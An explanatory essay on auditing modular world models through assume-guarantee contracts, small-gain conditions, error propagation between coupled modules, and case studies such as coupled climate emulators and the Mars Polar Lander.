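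Suppose that under α the controller always sends the pumps their full share, so a = 1. The station guarantees that p is at least 0.8, so the pumps receive at least 0.8, as the reservoir's contract assumes. The reservoir's guarantee implies both the station's assumption and the composite's guarantee, so the wiring passes the check.

Now suppose α lets the controller hold back 5% of the pumps' share. The guarantees then ensure only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 for the pumps, which is less than the reservoir's contract assumes, so the wiring fails although neither module has changed. This is a real danger in this crude model. If both modules start at full supply and the controller always holds back 5%, supply falls by 5% on each circuit of the loop, and cooling is down to 77% after nine hours. Both modules keep their contracts throughout, because each receives too little before it supplies too little.

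No module review would meet this obligation, even if the hydrologist and the engineer each did their job perfectly, because neither job includes comparing 0.76 with 0.8. The wiring check does apply to the composite, but it takes little work because it uses only the contracts and the wiring. For the twenty modules whose composite has 10²⁰ states, it has to establish only twenty assumptions and one overall guarantee.

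A failed check doesn't always mean that the composite is unsafe, because the contracts may guarantee less than the modules can deliver. If the station could make 90% of its normal electricity with 80% of its cooling, its contract could guarantee that. The pumps would then receive at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the wiring would pass.

A program can do much of this work. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) describes a tool that takes a hierarchical design, splits off the top-level connections as an extra module, and verifies each module separately. But someone still has to write a contract for every module, including the one made of connections.

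### Why a circular argument can be sound

The reservoir's guarantee depends on the station's electricity, and the station's guarantee depends on the reservoir's water. This sounds like two strangers vouching for each other, but it is sound for the claim that neither supply ever falls below 80%. The proof is by induction over time:

1. At the start, both modules supply at least 80%.
2. Suppose that both supply at least 80% in some hour. With the controller sending the pumps their full share, each module receives at least 80% in that hour. By its contract, each then supplies at least 80% in the next hour.
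3. So both supply at least 80% in every hour.

One can also look for the first hour in which either module supplies too little. Both modules supplied enough in the hour before, so the one that then supplied too little had received enough and broke its contract.

The proof needs the safe start because, if both modules start at 50%, they stay there forever without breaking their contracts. It also needs the delay because, if each output matched its input instantly, both supplies could drop to 50% at the same moment, with neither module failing first. Moore machines exclude this case by definition, and Ishii's version excludes it by requiring that the dependencies within a single step never form a loop.

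The wording of the contracts also matters. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a strict version, in which the guarantee has to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption does. If the contract used the more obvious wording, which requires the guarantee only when the assumption holds throughout a run, the station could cut its output to 50% today and still satisfy its contract if the reservoir fell short tomorrow.

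Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, showed that several sound rules can't prove certain true properties of simple systems. Most of the examples concern eventual behaviour, but some rules also can't prove some true claims that something never happens. Namjoshi and Trefler also found a circular rule that can prove every true property if someone supplies the right helper statements, and they showed that these statements need to mention only variables on the interfaces.

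That is encouraging for module review, but it doesn't mean the helper statements will be short. Namjoshi and Trefler also discuss a rule that goes through the modules in order, without circularity. It too can prove everything, but trivially, because each intermediate statement can describe the complete behaviour of all the modules so far. A contract like that would be no easier to audit than the composite.

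### Why the same argument fails for recovery

Suppose an accident has cut both the electricity and the cooling water to zero. The station's contract is now that if cooling water eventually returns, electricity eventually will too. The reservoir's contract is that if electricity eventually returns, cooling water eventually will too. Both contracts are true in the crude model, since each module passes on what it receives after an hour's delay. But neither supply ever returns, because the pumps have no electricity and the station has no cooling. The contracts still hold because neither one's assumption ever comes true.

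This is Abadi and Lamport's example with water and electricity in place of numbers. In the original, two processes repeatedly copy each other's variables, which both start at 0. The processes satisfy contracts about the variables always being 0 and contracts about them eventually being 1, but only the first kind combines correctly.

A promise that something will always hold can be broken only at a particular moment, so one module must break it first. There is no moment at which a module breaks a promise to recover eventually, and Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Computer scientists call the first kind of promise a safety property and the second a liveness property. These names can mislead, because a promise to restore a hospital's power eventually is a liveness property even though patients' safety depends on it.

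Adding deadlines to the contracts can expose circular reasoning. Suppose the station's contract says that electricity will be back by hour 6 if cooling is back by hour 5, the reservoir's says that cooling will be back by hour 5 if electricity is back by hour 4, and so on back to hour 0, when neither is available. The proof fails, which shows that the composite needs something to start the pumps. If it includes a diesel generator that can run them in the first hour, the proof succeeds. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies a similar idea to computer networks by writing the time explicitly into the contracts.

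According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Amir Pnueli's early method for proving that something will eventually happen prevented promises of this kind from depending on each other in a circle, and Kenneth McMillan later found a rule that allows it. Capucci and Myers's rule covers only claims about staying in safe states, but they plan to extend it to more general claims about behaviour over time.

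### Proofs about working systems

The method has worked on more than toy examples. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, applied it to two-phase commit, a protocol in which several databases must either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. A manager tells the databases to commit only after every one has reported that it is prepared. For each component, a program searched for a statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever the component does, as long as the component's assumption holds. This statement serves as φ. Joining the statements with "and" gives a proof for the whole protocol.

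Dardik and Kang also found a proof for an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. They say no existing automatic tool of this kind could handle the protocol, and their own method needed some human help.

*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the safety of a program with two modules that call each other, one written in C and the other in a small language modelled on Rust. The program sorts data into ten buckets, and one function chooses the bucket by taking the remainder after division. Its contract assumes that the number of buckets isn't zero, because otherwise the function could divide by zero. The contract also guarantees that the result is smaller than the number of buckets, because otherwise the other module could read past the end of its list of buckets. A proof checker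 verified the whole argument, down to the machine-level code.

These results show that contracts can work for modules that depend on each other. They are weaker evidence about world models, because people designed the interfaces in these programs and could make sure they were complete. Even in software, a memory error can let one module corrupt another without going through a declared interface, and much of Wu and colleagues' work goes into excluding such errors. The physical systems in a world model can also affect each other in ways its interfaces omit, as when a power station warms a reservoir, and a compiler can't prevent that.

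### Replacing a detailed module with a coarser one

A single module may still be too detailed to review comfortably. Capucci and Myers's substitution rule lets reviewers check a simpler, coarse module instead. The rule requires a function σ that assigns a coarse state to every detailed state. Updating the detailed module and then applying σ must give the same coarse state as applying σ first and then updating the coarse module. The two modules' outputs must also correspond. Under these conditions, if the coarse module satisfies its contract, so does the detailed one. The detailed module's safe states are those that σ maps to safe coarse states.

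For example, a detailed reservoir module might track the water depth at a thousand points, while the coarse one tracks only the total volume. A hydrologist could read the coarse module and leave a program to verify σ. This works if the volume determines how much water comes out. If the flow also depends on the depth at the intake, two detailed states with the same volume can release different amounts of water, so no suitable σ exists and the rule gives no assurance.

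Modules that allow several possible next states don't have to agree as exactly. The coarse module only has to be a sound overapproximation of the detailed one.

*Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) uses a similar relation for modules with random behaviour. For every random step the detailed module can take, the coarse one must have a step whose probabilities match. A program can check this in time polynomial in the size of the models, and it produces a counterexample if the match fails. To find a match, the program may split a probability into smaller pieces. The paper's learning algorithm can also construct the coarse module automatically, which would spare auditors some of the hardest work.

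### Modules that change continuously

Many models of physical systems consist of differential equations, and here "safe or unsafe" is often too blunt. Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no statements with quantities. Now φ measures how far the module is from its normal state and is zero only in that state, while α measures the size of the disturbance coming in. The contract requires that

dφ/dt ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

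where κ(φ) is a restoring effect that is stronger the further the module is from normal. A function φ that satisfies this is a Lyapunov function. It is useful to a reviewer because it can be checked against the equations directly, without solving them.

Suppose a cooling shortfall c affects the shortfall x in the station's electricity according to dx/dt = 0.5c − x. Then φ can be x itself, which shrinks whenever it is more than half of c, so the station's gain is 0.5, as before.

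Now let the reservoir behave in the same way, with a cooling shortfall y, and add a drought of strength q, so that dy/dt = 0.5x + q − y. Connecting the two makes c equal to y. Adding the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = q − 0.5(x + y)

The composite still recovers, but the loop cancels half of the restoring effect. Capucci and Myers track this with a term they call slack, and their wiring check requires some restoring effect to remain. If each module passed on its whole shortfall instead of half, none would remain. The total shortfall would then follow d(x + y)/dt = q, so a steady drought would increase it without limit, even though each module is stable by itself.

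### Requirements that don't compose

Some requirements can fail in the composite even though every module meets them. Secrecy is the classic case. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a requirement called noninterference. In SRI's summary, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

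Joining modules can reveal a secret. For example, two modules might exchange private messages, each sending a random number of them. At a shared signal, each publishes whether the total number of private messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Neither announcement alone reveals anything about the messages received, because the random number sent could have made the total either odd or even.

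Now suppose the first module also receives secret messages from outside. Both modules count the messages they exchange, but only the first counts the secret ones. If one module publishes "odd" and the other "even", everyone knows that an odd number of secret messages has arrived.

McCullough (1988) examined this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits McCullough with showing that a system can violate noninterference even when each of its modules satisfies it. Feedback loops cause the failure. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that modules joined without feedback preserve noninterference, and gave a way of joining them that preserves it even with feedback. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes another solution, which is to hold each module to a stricter requirement,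 restrictiveness, that the composite inherits.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explained why Abadi and Lamport's theorem can't be used to prove secrecy. "Cooling never falls below 80%" is true or false of a single run of the system, but secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs. To tell whether a published number reveals a secret, we need to know what the system could have published if the secret had been different.

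McLean's argument implies that proving a sound overapproximation keeps a secret doesn't show that the real system does. A coarse module that might publish anything at any time reveals nothing, because its output has no connection with the secret. But the secret is among the things it might publish, so a detailed module that always publishes the secret still fits within the coarse one. A safety specification that says what may influence what therefore can't rely on the usual strategy of allowing for everything that might happen.

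The problem also affects practical tools. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two systems can each satisfy the secrecy condition that several such tools enforce, yet violate it when run in parallel. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends contracts to cover sets of possible runs. In its main example, two components each have a secrecy contract, and the theory is used to work out what else the design needs for the whole to keep the secret. Contracts for secrecy are therefore possible, but they need a richer language and different composition rules.

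### Probabilities need information about dependence

The power station's safety specification, which limits the chance of losing cooling within a year, also belongs to this difficult category. In any one year the station either loses cooling or doesn't, so the chance is a property of the whole set of possible years.

The natural approach is to attach a probability to each contract. Suppose each of twenty modules has a 99% chance of meeting its guarantee for a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all twenty meet their guarantees is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance is still at least 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 80%. So when the modules are reliable and all of them have to work, allowing for dependence lowers the bound only slightly.

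Whether modules fail independently matters far more when they are unreliable. If four modules each work 75% of the time, all four work together 32% of the time if their failures are independent, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is zero. Independence also matters for backups. Two pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both be out of action one time in 10,000 if they fail independently, and one time in 100 if they always fail together.

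Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption on AI agents that work under contracts of this kind. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed a task to another. When both were copies of the same language model, they both failed in 90% of the trials in which either did. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference.

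These were agents carrying out tasks, and the modules of a world model might behave differently. But the result is a good reason not to assume independence when the same AI wrote the models of both a pump and its backup.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose measuring how often components fail together and calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, increasing the number of measured statistics from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. They warn against fitting a standard formula for dependence instead, because if the formula is wrong, more data only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. For a world model, these measurements would require comparing modules with real outcomes to see when they fail, which is hard to do for rare disasters.

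Multiplying is legitimate in one situation, when combining confidence levels from independent verifications. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems that contain machine-learned parts, does this for two contracts. Confidence here means the chance that a verification hasn't given a wrong result. Testers can make their tests independent by drawing separate samples, but they can't control whether a drought disables two pumps at once.

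### The proof is still about the model

All these rules prove conclusions only about the composite model. Suppose the author of the reservoir module didn't know about silt. In the module, 80% of the normal electricity always produces 80% of the normal water, so the module meets its contract, the wiring check passes, and the proof is valid. But the real reservoir has silted up and supplies only 70% of the normal water with the same electricity. The real station therefore receives less water than its contract assumes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, and rechecking the proof wouldn't reveal the problem.

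Nor can the wiring check find the missing temperature connection, because no contract mentions temperature.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a model that explicitly allows for its deviation from the real system. A reservoir module could allow the supply to range from 60% to 100% of what the pumps bring in. The module would then break its 80% contract, and the auditors would learn that the design has no margin for silt. But a module author who has never thought of silt has no reason to choose 60%.

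## Do errors in one module stay local once the modules are joined?

An error in one module usually reaches others. Whether it stays small depends mainly on the loops between modules and on how long the model runs. If stable modules form a chain without loops, a limited error in one causes only limited errors in the rest. In a loop, the same error can settle at a few times its original size or grow without limit. Reading one module isn't enough to tell which will happen.

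A "local" error could mean one that never reaches other modules, one that reaches them but stays below some limit, or one that spreads but that an auditor can still trace to the faulty module. A limit is enough for a safety proof, which can include a margin for errors of a known size, but repairing the model requires tracing the error.

### One small mistake in a loop

Suppose the reservoir module tracks a daily shortfall of water and the power-station module tracks a daily shortfall of electricity. Each day, a module keeps half of its own shortfall from the day before and adds k times the other module's, where k is the strength of the connection. The only error is in the reservoir module, which adds 1 unit too much shortfall every day, perhaps because its author overestimated evaporation.

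Let x be the error in the reservoir's shortfall and y the error in the station's. The errors follow the same rules as the shortfalls:

x tomorrow = 0.5x + ky + 1

y tomorrow = 0.5y + kx

With no connection, the reservoir's error settles at 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A hydrologist who tested the module alone, using correct electricity figures, would find that error. Joining the modules changes it:

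| Day | Reservoir alone | Reservoir, k = 0.4 | Station, k = 0.4 | Reservoir, k = 0.6 | Station, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 83 | 82 |
| Eventually | 2.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | no limit | no limit |

When k is 0.4, the error has a limit of almost three times what the hydrologist found. The station module is faultless, but its output is nearly as wrong as the reservoir module's. When k is 0.6, the errors soon grow by about 10% a day. Making the reservoir module ten times as accurate would only delay the errors from reaching any given large size by about 24 days.

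An auditor can sometimes trace the mistake to one module. With k at 0.4, one who knows k and has real measurements of both water and electricity can calculate how much error each module should have picked up from the other, and so find the extra unit in the reservoir module. Measurements of water alone aren't enough, because a faultless reservoir module joined to a station module that errs by 1.25 units a day would have the same final error of 5.6. The surest method is to feed each module real measurements in place of the other's output. The reservoir module's error then falls to 2 and the station module's to 0, but this requires good data at every interface.

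### The small-gain condition

The two cases differ because the modules' gains differ. If the reservoir's shortfall stays 1 unit too high, the station's eventually becomes 2k units too high, because a module that keeps half of its shortfall each day doubles any lasting input. Each module's gain is therefore 0.8 when k is 0.4 and 1.2 when k is 0.6.

An error that travels around the loop passes through both modules. In the milder case, each trip multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reservoir's original error of 2 comes back as 1.28, then 0.82, and so on, and the total, including the original 2, approaches 2 / (1 − 0.64), or about 5.6. In the other case, each trip multiplies the error by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so the total grows without limit.

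Control engineers call the requirement that this product be less than 1 the small-gain condition. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended it to any number of modules. If the gains are constant, they form a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of module j on module i. The composite is stable if the table's spectral radius is less than 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which errors eventually grow or shrink each time the table is applied to them.

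Checking modules in pairs isn't enough. If each of twenty modules affects each of the other nineteen with a gain of 0.1, the loop between any two has a product of only 0.01, so every pair looks safe. But each module receives errors from nineteen others, so the spectral radius is 1.9 and the condition fails.

Dashkovskiy and colleagues also confirm that a chain of stable modules without loops is itself stable, however long it is. Errors stay bounded, but the bound may be large. For example, ten modules in a row, each with a gain of 2, multiply an error by 1,024.

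The condition is attractive for auditing because reviewers can estimate each gain from a single module, and a program can then combine the gains. It does much the same job as the slack in Capucci and Myers's contracts. But it has several weaknesses:

- **Gains close to the limit.** If k rises from 0.45 to 0.49, the reservoir's final error rises from about 10 to about 50. A small mistake in estimating k then matters far more than the original mistake about evaporation.
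- **Gains that change with size.** Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example of two modules that each pass on slightly less than they receive, with a loss that becomes negligible for large disturbances. The loop shrinks disturbances of every size, yet a constant outside disturbance of less than a thousandth of a unit can hold both modules at 10 units. The theorem therefore requires a safety margin that doesn't vanish as disturbances grow.
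- **Effects that cancel.** Gains measure the size of an effect but ignore its direction. Suppose the station responds to a water shortage by sending the pumps extra electricity from a reserve. With k at 0.6, the gains still multiply to 1.44, but the reservoir's error now settles at about 0.8, which is less than the 2 it would have alone. So joining modules can also shrink errors, and a composite that fails the test may be perfectly stable.

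The most serious problem is that the test uses gains taken from the model. If the true k is 0.6 and both modules use 0.4, the composite passes the test but predicts that a shortfall will fade by about 10% a day, when it will actually grow by about 10% a day. Neither error looks large within its own module.

### Weak connections over long periods

Dividing the world where connections are weak keeps errors mostly local over short periods, but not over long ones. Suppose two rooms have a well-insulated wall between them, and the difference between their temperatures shrinks by 2% a day. Over a day, each room can be modelled almost as if the other weren't there. But after a month almost half of the difference has gone, and after a year the rooms are at practically the same temperature.

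Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved a general result about nearly decomposable systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and very weak ones between groups. Such a system behaves like a combination of independent groups and a much simpler system with one variable for each group. The groups look separate in the short run, but the system's long-run behavior depends on how they affect each other through those single variables.

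This helps module review in one respect. Someone studying how the building changes over months needs only one temperature per room and can ignore differences within the room. Similarly, a coarse module may be enough to answer a long-run safety question. But a short test can't show that a weak connection is safe to leave out. Engineers could run a station and a reservoir for a week, find no sign that either warms the other, and still mispredict summer temperatures because they left the connection out.

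A weak connection between modules doesn't necessarily cause trouble in the long run. In the numerical example, setting k to 0.05 would raise the reservoir's final error only from 2 to 2.02, because each module loses half of any disturbance every day. Weak connections matter over time when something persists or accumulates, such as heat, silt or debt. A reviewer should therefore check what each module stores and how quickly the stored quantity dissipates.

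Courtois (*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, 1975) worked out how accurately a system with random behaviour can be approximated by studying its weakly connected groups of parts separately. The accuracy depends on the strongest connection between groups and on properties of the groups themselves, including how strongly the parts within each group are connected. Studying modules separately may therefore be less accurate for one world model than for another, even if the connections between modules are equally weak in both.

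Many natural and social systems are nearly decomposable, but some of their parts, such as electricity, connect strongly to almost everything. An author can give electricity its own module, but that module will have large gains to most of the others.

### Modules that are rarely wrong

The reservoir module was slightly wrong every day, but another module might be exactly right on most days and badly wrong on a few. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues suits such occasional errors, because ε is the chance that the model is wrong at all in a given step.

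The bound shrinks quickly as the number of modules grows. Suppose each of twenty modules has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at each step, and any such error makes the composite wrong. In the worst case the chances add up, so the composite's ε is one in fifty. Over a hundred steps, the guaranteed probability that the specification holds falls from about 90% for a single module to about 13% for all twenty.

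The bound also does not account for the size of an error. The reservoir module with its extra unit is wrong every day, so ε is 1 and the bound is zero from the start. But when k is 0.4, neither error reaches 6 units, and a proof with a margin of 6 would still be valid. A large world model will probably contain both kinds of fault, so its auditors would need both kinds of calculation.

*Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* (Gebler, Larsen and Tini, 2016) studies the conditions under which small differences between probabilistic models stay small when the models become parts of a larger one. It measures the distance between two models on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if no outside observer could tell the models apart, and 1 if one model can immediately do something the other can't. Between these extremes, the distance depends on how closely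 each model can match the other's possible steps and their probabilities.

Suppose someone replaces each module with a slightly inaccurate version. How far the composite moves depends on how the modules fit together:

- If the composite chooses between modules, it moves no further than the least accurate module does.
- If the modules run one after another or side by side, the distances at worst add up. This includes modules that exchange signals as they run.
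- If the composite repeats or replicates a module, it can move further than that sum, but by no more than a fixed multiple of it.
- If a module can duplicate itself, as running programs can in some operating systems, no fixed multiple is enough. The composite's error still shrinks towards zero as the module's does.

These results are encouraging for rare errors. Twenty modules running side by side, each within 0.001 of the truth, give a composite within 0.02. The results are consistent with the example in which errors grow by 10% a day, because a reservoir module whose published figure is wrong every day is already at distance 1 from a correct one on this scale, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that distance.

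Repetition is the weak point for a world model because small chances of error accumulate over its many steps, as in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. Discounting later steps in the distance can keep the total small even for an endless process, but a safety specification for a whole year shouldn't treat a disaster in November as less serious than one in January.

Copies of a module cause a similar problem. *Compositionality of Approximate Bisimulation for Probabilistic Systems* (2013), which uses a related measure of distance, found that all the standard ways of combining processes limit errors, except operations that replicate a process and run the copies in step. An AI author might well write one pump module and use it fifty times, and a fault in that module could then make all fifty copies go wrong together.

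Gebler and colleagues also use their bounds in reverse for a network protocol, starting with a requirement on the whole system and deriving how accurate each component must be. Auditors could do the same for persistent errors. For example, to keep the reservoir's error below 1 unit when k is 0.4, its module may err by no more than 0.18 units a day.

### Inputs that nobody tested

All these calculations assume that a module behaves as well in the composite as it did in testing. But its inputs now come from other modules, whose errors can push those inputs outside the range that anyone checked.

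Suppose an engineer knows that the reservoir module alone is off by 2 units, and tests the station module with water figures that are wrong by up to 3. Once the modules are joined with k at 0.4, the error in those figures passes 3 after about a week and ends at 5.6. The engineer estimated the station's gain only for errors up to 3, so the estimate may not hold for larger ones. If the gain is higher for those, the station sends back a larger error, which pushes both modules further out of range. An AI planner searching the model for good actions could also choose ones that take the model outside the tested range.

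If a contract states the range of inputs the module assumes, a program can raise an alarm when an input falls outside that range, but the alarm doesn't supply a correct prediction.

### Ranges that become too wide to use

A cautious author can have each module give a range of possible values instead of a single figure. These ranges remain correct when the modules are joined, but they can become too wide to be useful.

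If both modules can err by up to 1 unit a day in either direction, and k is 0.4, each final range must extend 10 units on either side. If the daily errors behaved like independent coin tosses, the typical error would be only about 1.8 units. The wide range is still the right one to use, because nobody has ruled out errors that are always in the same direction.

Sometimes an error range is wide only because of how it was calculated. In the station that responds to a water shortage by sending the pumps extra electricity, with k at 0.6, existing errors shrink by about 22% a day overall if neither module makes new ones. But a program that keeps a separate range for each module doesn't account for the tendency of their errors to cancel, so its ranges have to cover the worst combination every day, and they widen by 10% a day. Starting from 1 unit either way, they reach about 17 units either way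 after thirty days, when the real errors are below a thousandth of a unit.

The remedy is to record how the errors vary together. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) does this within each subsystem of a weakly connected network, using symmetrical many-sided shapes called zonotopes. These shapes become more complicated at every time step, so the size of the calculation grows with the square of the number of steps. The method can limit their complexity, but this makes the results more cautious, and the program may find no solution even where one exists.

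An overly wide range makes the verifier reject safe actions, but it doesn't make a false proof succeed. For example, "Cooling will be between 0% and 100% of normal" is certainly true, but no controller could be shown to satisfy a specification using that range, and operators would be tempted to narrow it without good evidence.

### What happened when climate scientists joined their models

Climate scientists have the longest experience of joining large models built by different teams. In the 1980s and 1990s, many atmosphere and ocean models looked realistic alone but drifted towards an unrealistic climate when joined. Separate tests had hidden part of the problem. An atmosphere model might send too much heat into the sea, but when researchers set the sea temperature from observations, the extra heat could not change it. In the joined model, the extra heat warmed the sea, which then affected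 the atmosphere.

Many groups responded with flux corrections, artificial amounts of heat and fresh water added at the sea surface to cancel the drift. These kept the error within limits but didn't show which module was at fault. An auditor would find a number at the interface that corresponds to no physical mechanism. Later models improved enough for many groups to drop the corrections.

Researchers have recently repeated the exercise with emulators, which are neural networks trained to imitate slower physical models or past weather. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), a paper on another climate emulator, reports that the atmosphere emulator ACE2 ran stably for 1,000 simulated years when researchers supplied the sea temperature. On its own, ACE2 has only made forecasts of about ten days, which assume that the sea's current state persists.

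*SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) joined a version of ACE2 to an ocean emulator called Samudra, which a separate team had developed. The modules exchange physical quantities. The atmosphere module sends heat, moisture and wind stress to the ocean module, which returns sea temperature and sea ice. The atmosphere module takes 20 six-hour steps for each five-day step of the ocean module. Both learned from the same 200-year simulation by a physical climate model, so the researchers knew what the composite should produce.

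Before joining the modules, the researchers trained each on correct inputs from that simulation. When they first ran the two together, the typical error in long-run average surface temperature was about 2.3°C, much larger than for either module alone. They then retrained the ocean module while it was connected to the unchanged atmosphere module, and the error fell to about 0.36°C. Much of the improvement came in the first pass through the training data. Retraining both modules together afterward produced a smaller gain.

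The repair took only about 28,000 updates over two rounds of joint training, compared with more than 800,000 for the separate training, although each joint update involves simulating twenty days of the coupled climate. The finished model ran stably for centuries, with errors similar to those of the separate emulators. This is good evidence that errors in a large composite model can stay within limits.

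Duncan and colleagues traced much of the 2.3°C to the timing of the data, however, so it doesn't measure how far module errors spread. The ocean data were five-day averages, which the researchers had matched to the atmosphere data at the end of each five-day period instead of the middle. Correcting this 2.5-day offset removed the large errors in sea temperature. Small differences in how the teams had prepared their sea-ice data had also caused errors near coasts in early versions. In both cases, the modules had been trained on slightly different definitions of the quantities they exchanged.

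Retraining had reduced these errors without anyone finding the cause. This helps forecasting but makes auditing harder, because a module can learn to compensate for a fault elsewhere in the system. It may then perform worse alone, or stop working well when someone fixes the fault. Duncan and colleagues saw a hint of this when correcting the timing slightly worsened some average patterns of temperature and rainfall, so they kept the old timing for their main results but recommended the corrected version for future work. However, they also found that joint training had hardly changed how the atmosphere module responds to sea temperature. Either way, a module that has passed review needs another review after retraining.

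Later projects differ on whether to retrain. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) trains ACE2 and Samudra separately on another climate model, then retrains both together for 40 passes through the data. In part of this joint training, the atmosphere module is scored only after the ocean module has responded to it once or twice, so that the atmosphere module learns from the interaction. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) joins ACE2 to a physical ocean model without retraining either, and adjusts only how the two exchange energy and water around sea ice. The paper presents this as a test of how ACE2 handles inputs unlike its training data, and reports that the test exposes biases. ACE2 also didn't produce some of the quantities that the ocean model needed.

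Joining the emulators also produced behaviour that neither could produce alone. SamudrACE generates its own El Niño cycle, in which the tropical Pacific warms and cools every few years as air and sea affect each other. But its cold phases are too weak, reaching 1.6°C below average, compared with 2.4°C in the original model, and it underestimates variations that take longer than four years. Duncan and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that more training data would help, though their tests suggest diminishing returns. The simulated average temperature stopped improving at about 80 years of data, while the simulated El Niño kept improving up to 160, so a composite can need much more data to reproduce slow interactions than to reproduce averages.

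## Which interactions escape module-by-module review?

Module review can miss any fault between modules, even when every module is correct within its own scope, because each reviewer sees only one side of the fault. Such faults include a missing connection, a cause that several modules share, two modules that change the same quantity at once, a word or unit that means different things to two modules, and behaviour that only the whole system has. Explicit wiring and cautious modelling address many of these faults, but they can't reveal a connection that nobody thought of.

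### A connection nobody drew

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. According to the usual explanation, given in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), the landing legs generated false signals as they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Nothing had broken. The noise from the legs was expected, and the software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing. A reviewer of the legs would have passed them, since noise doesn't stop a leg from unfolding. A reviewer of the software would have found that it responded to the signal as required. The missing line ran from the legs' unfolding to the touchdown signal.

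The power station that warms its own reservoir is the same kind of case, with no line for the wiring check to examine.

### A cause that two modules share

Suppose the power station now takes its cooling water from a river, so nothing connects it to the reservoir. A hospital gets its water from the reservoir and its electricity from the station. Each supply fails on 1% of days. The hospital can cope with either failure, but not with both on the same day.

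Each module predicts that its supply fails on 1% of days, and the hydrologist and the engineer could confirm this from decades of records. If the failures are independent, both supplies fail on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. But one drought could empty the reservoir and lower the river. If droughts cause every failure and always affect both supplies, both fail on 1% of days, or three or four days a year, even though neither module is wrong.

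A shared cause can matter even if it doesn't always make both supplies fail. Suppose droughts cover 2% of days and the supplies fail only during droughts, each with a separate 50% chance on each drought day. Each supply still fails on 1% of days overall. Both fail on a quarter of drought days, or 0.5% of all days, which is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

The independence assumption in AI-written models such as PoE-World and OneLife can hide this kind of interaction, but it saves a great deal of calculation. With twenty yes-or-no features, a model that treats them separately needs twenty probabilities for the next step, while one that allows any dependence must cover more than a million combinations. In OneLife, Khan and colleagues simulate a step by drawing a value for each feature separately and then combining the values into a state.

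The assumption does no harm in the coin-toss drought if the state records whether there is a drought. Each law then gives a 50% chance of failure on drought days and none on other days, and the model correctly predicts double failures on 0.5% of days. If the state leaves out the drought and anything that would reveal it, the best available law for each supply gives a 1% chance of failure every day, and the model predicts double failures on only 0.01% of days.

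Fitting the weights wouldn't expose the mistake. OneLife fits them to improve a sum of separate scores, one for each feature, so a day on which both supplies fail counts against this model no more than two single failures on different days. In PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues let the rules consult the whole history, so a rule could infer a drought from earlier failures, but only if the language model happened to write one that did.

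Khan and colleagues built their test world without hidden variables, so their results can't show how much error a missing cause would introduce. Even with a complete state, if a single earthquake could stop both supplies before the next step, the model would sample the two outcomes independently.

Safety engineers have long complained about similar assumptions. According to slides from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre, traditional probabilistic risk assessment requires failures to be independent, and tightly coupled, software-intensive systems no longer meet that requirement. The presenter adds that every accident they had seen came with an assessment showing that it couldn't happen. This is weak evidence, since someone who studies accidents rarely sees the assessments that turned out to be right.

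A shared cause can also lie inside the equipment. *CPS Engineering* (Ledinot, 2021) describes operators of factories, power plants and railways moving control software from dedicated machines to shared computing platforms. Two controllers that look separate in every diagram can then both stop because the computer they run on has stopped.

### Two modules that change the same quantity

Suppose the station draws on the reservoir again, and we add a module for farm irrigation. At the start of an hour, the reservoir holds 10 units of water above its safe minimum. Each module's rule is to take 6 units if at least 6 are available. Both modules read 10 and take 6, so the reservoir ends the hour 2 units below the minimum. The rule would protect the reservoir if only one module were drawing water.

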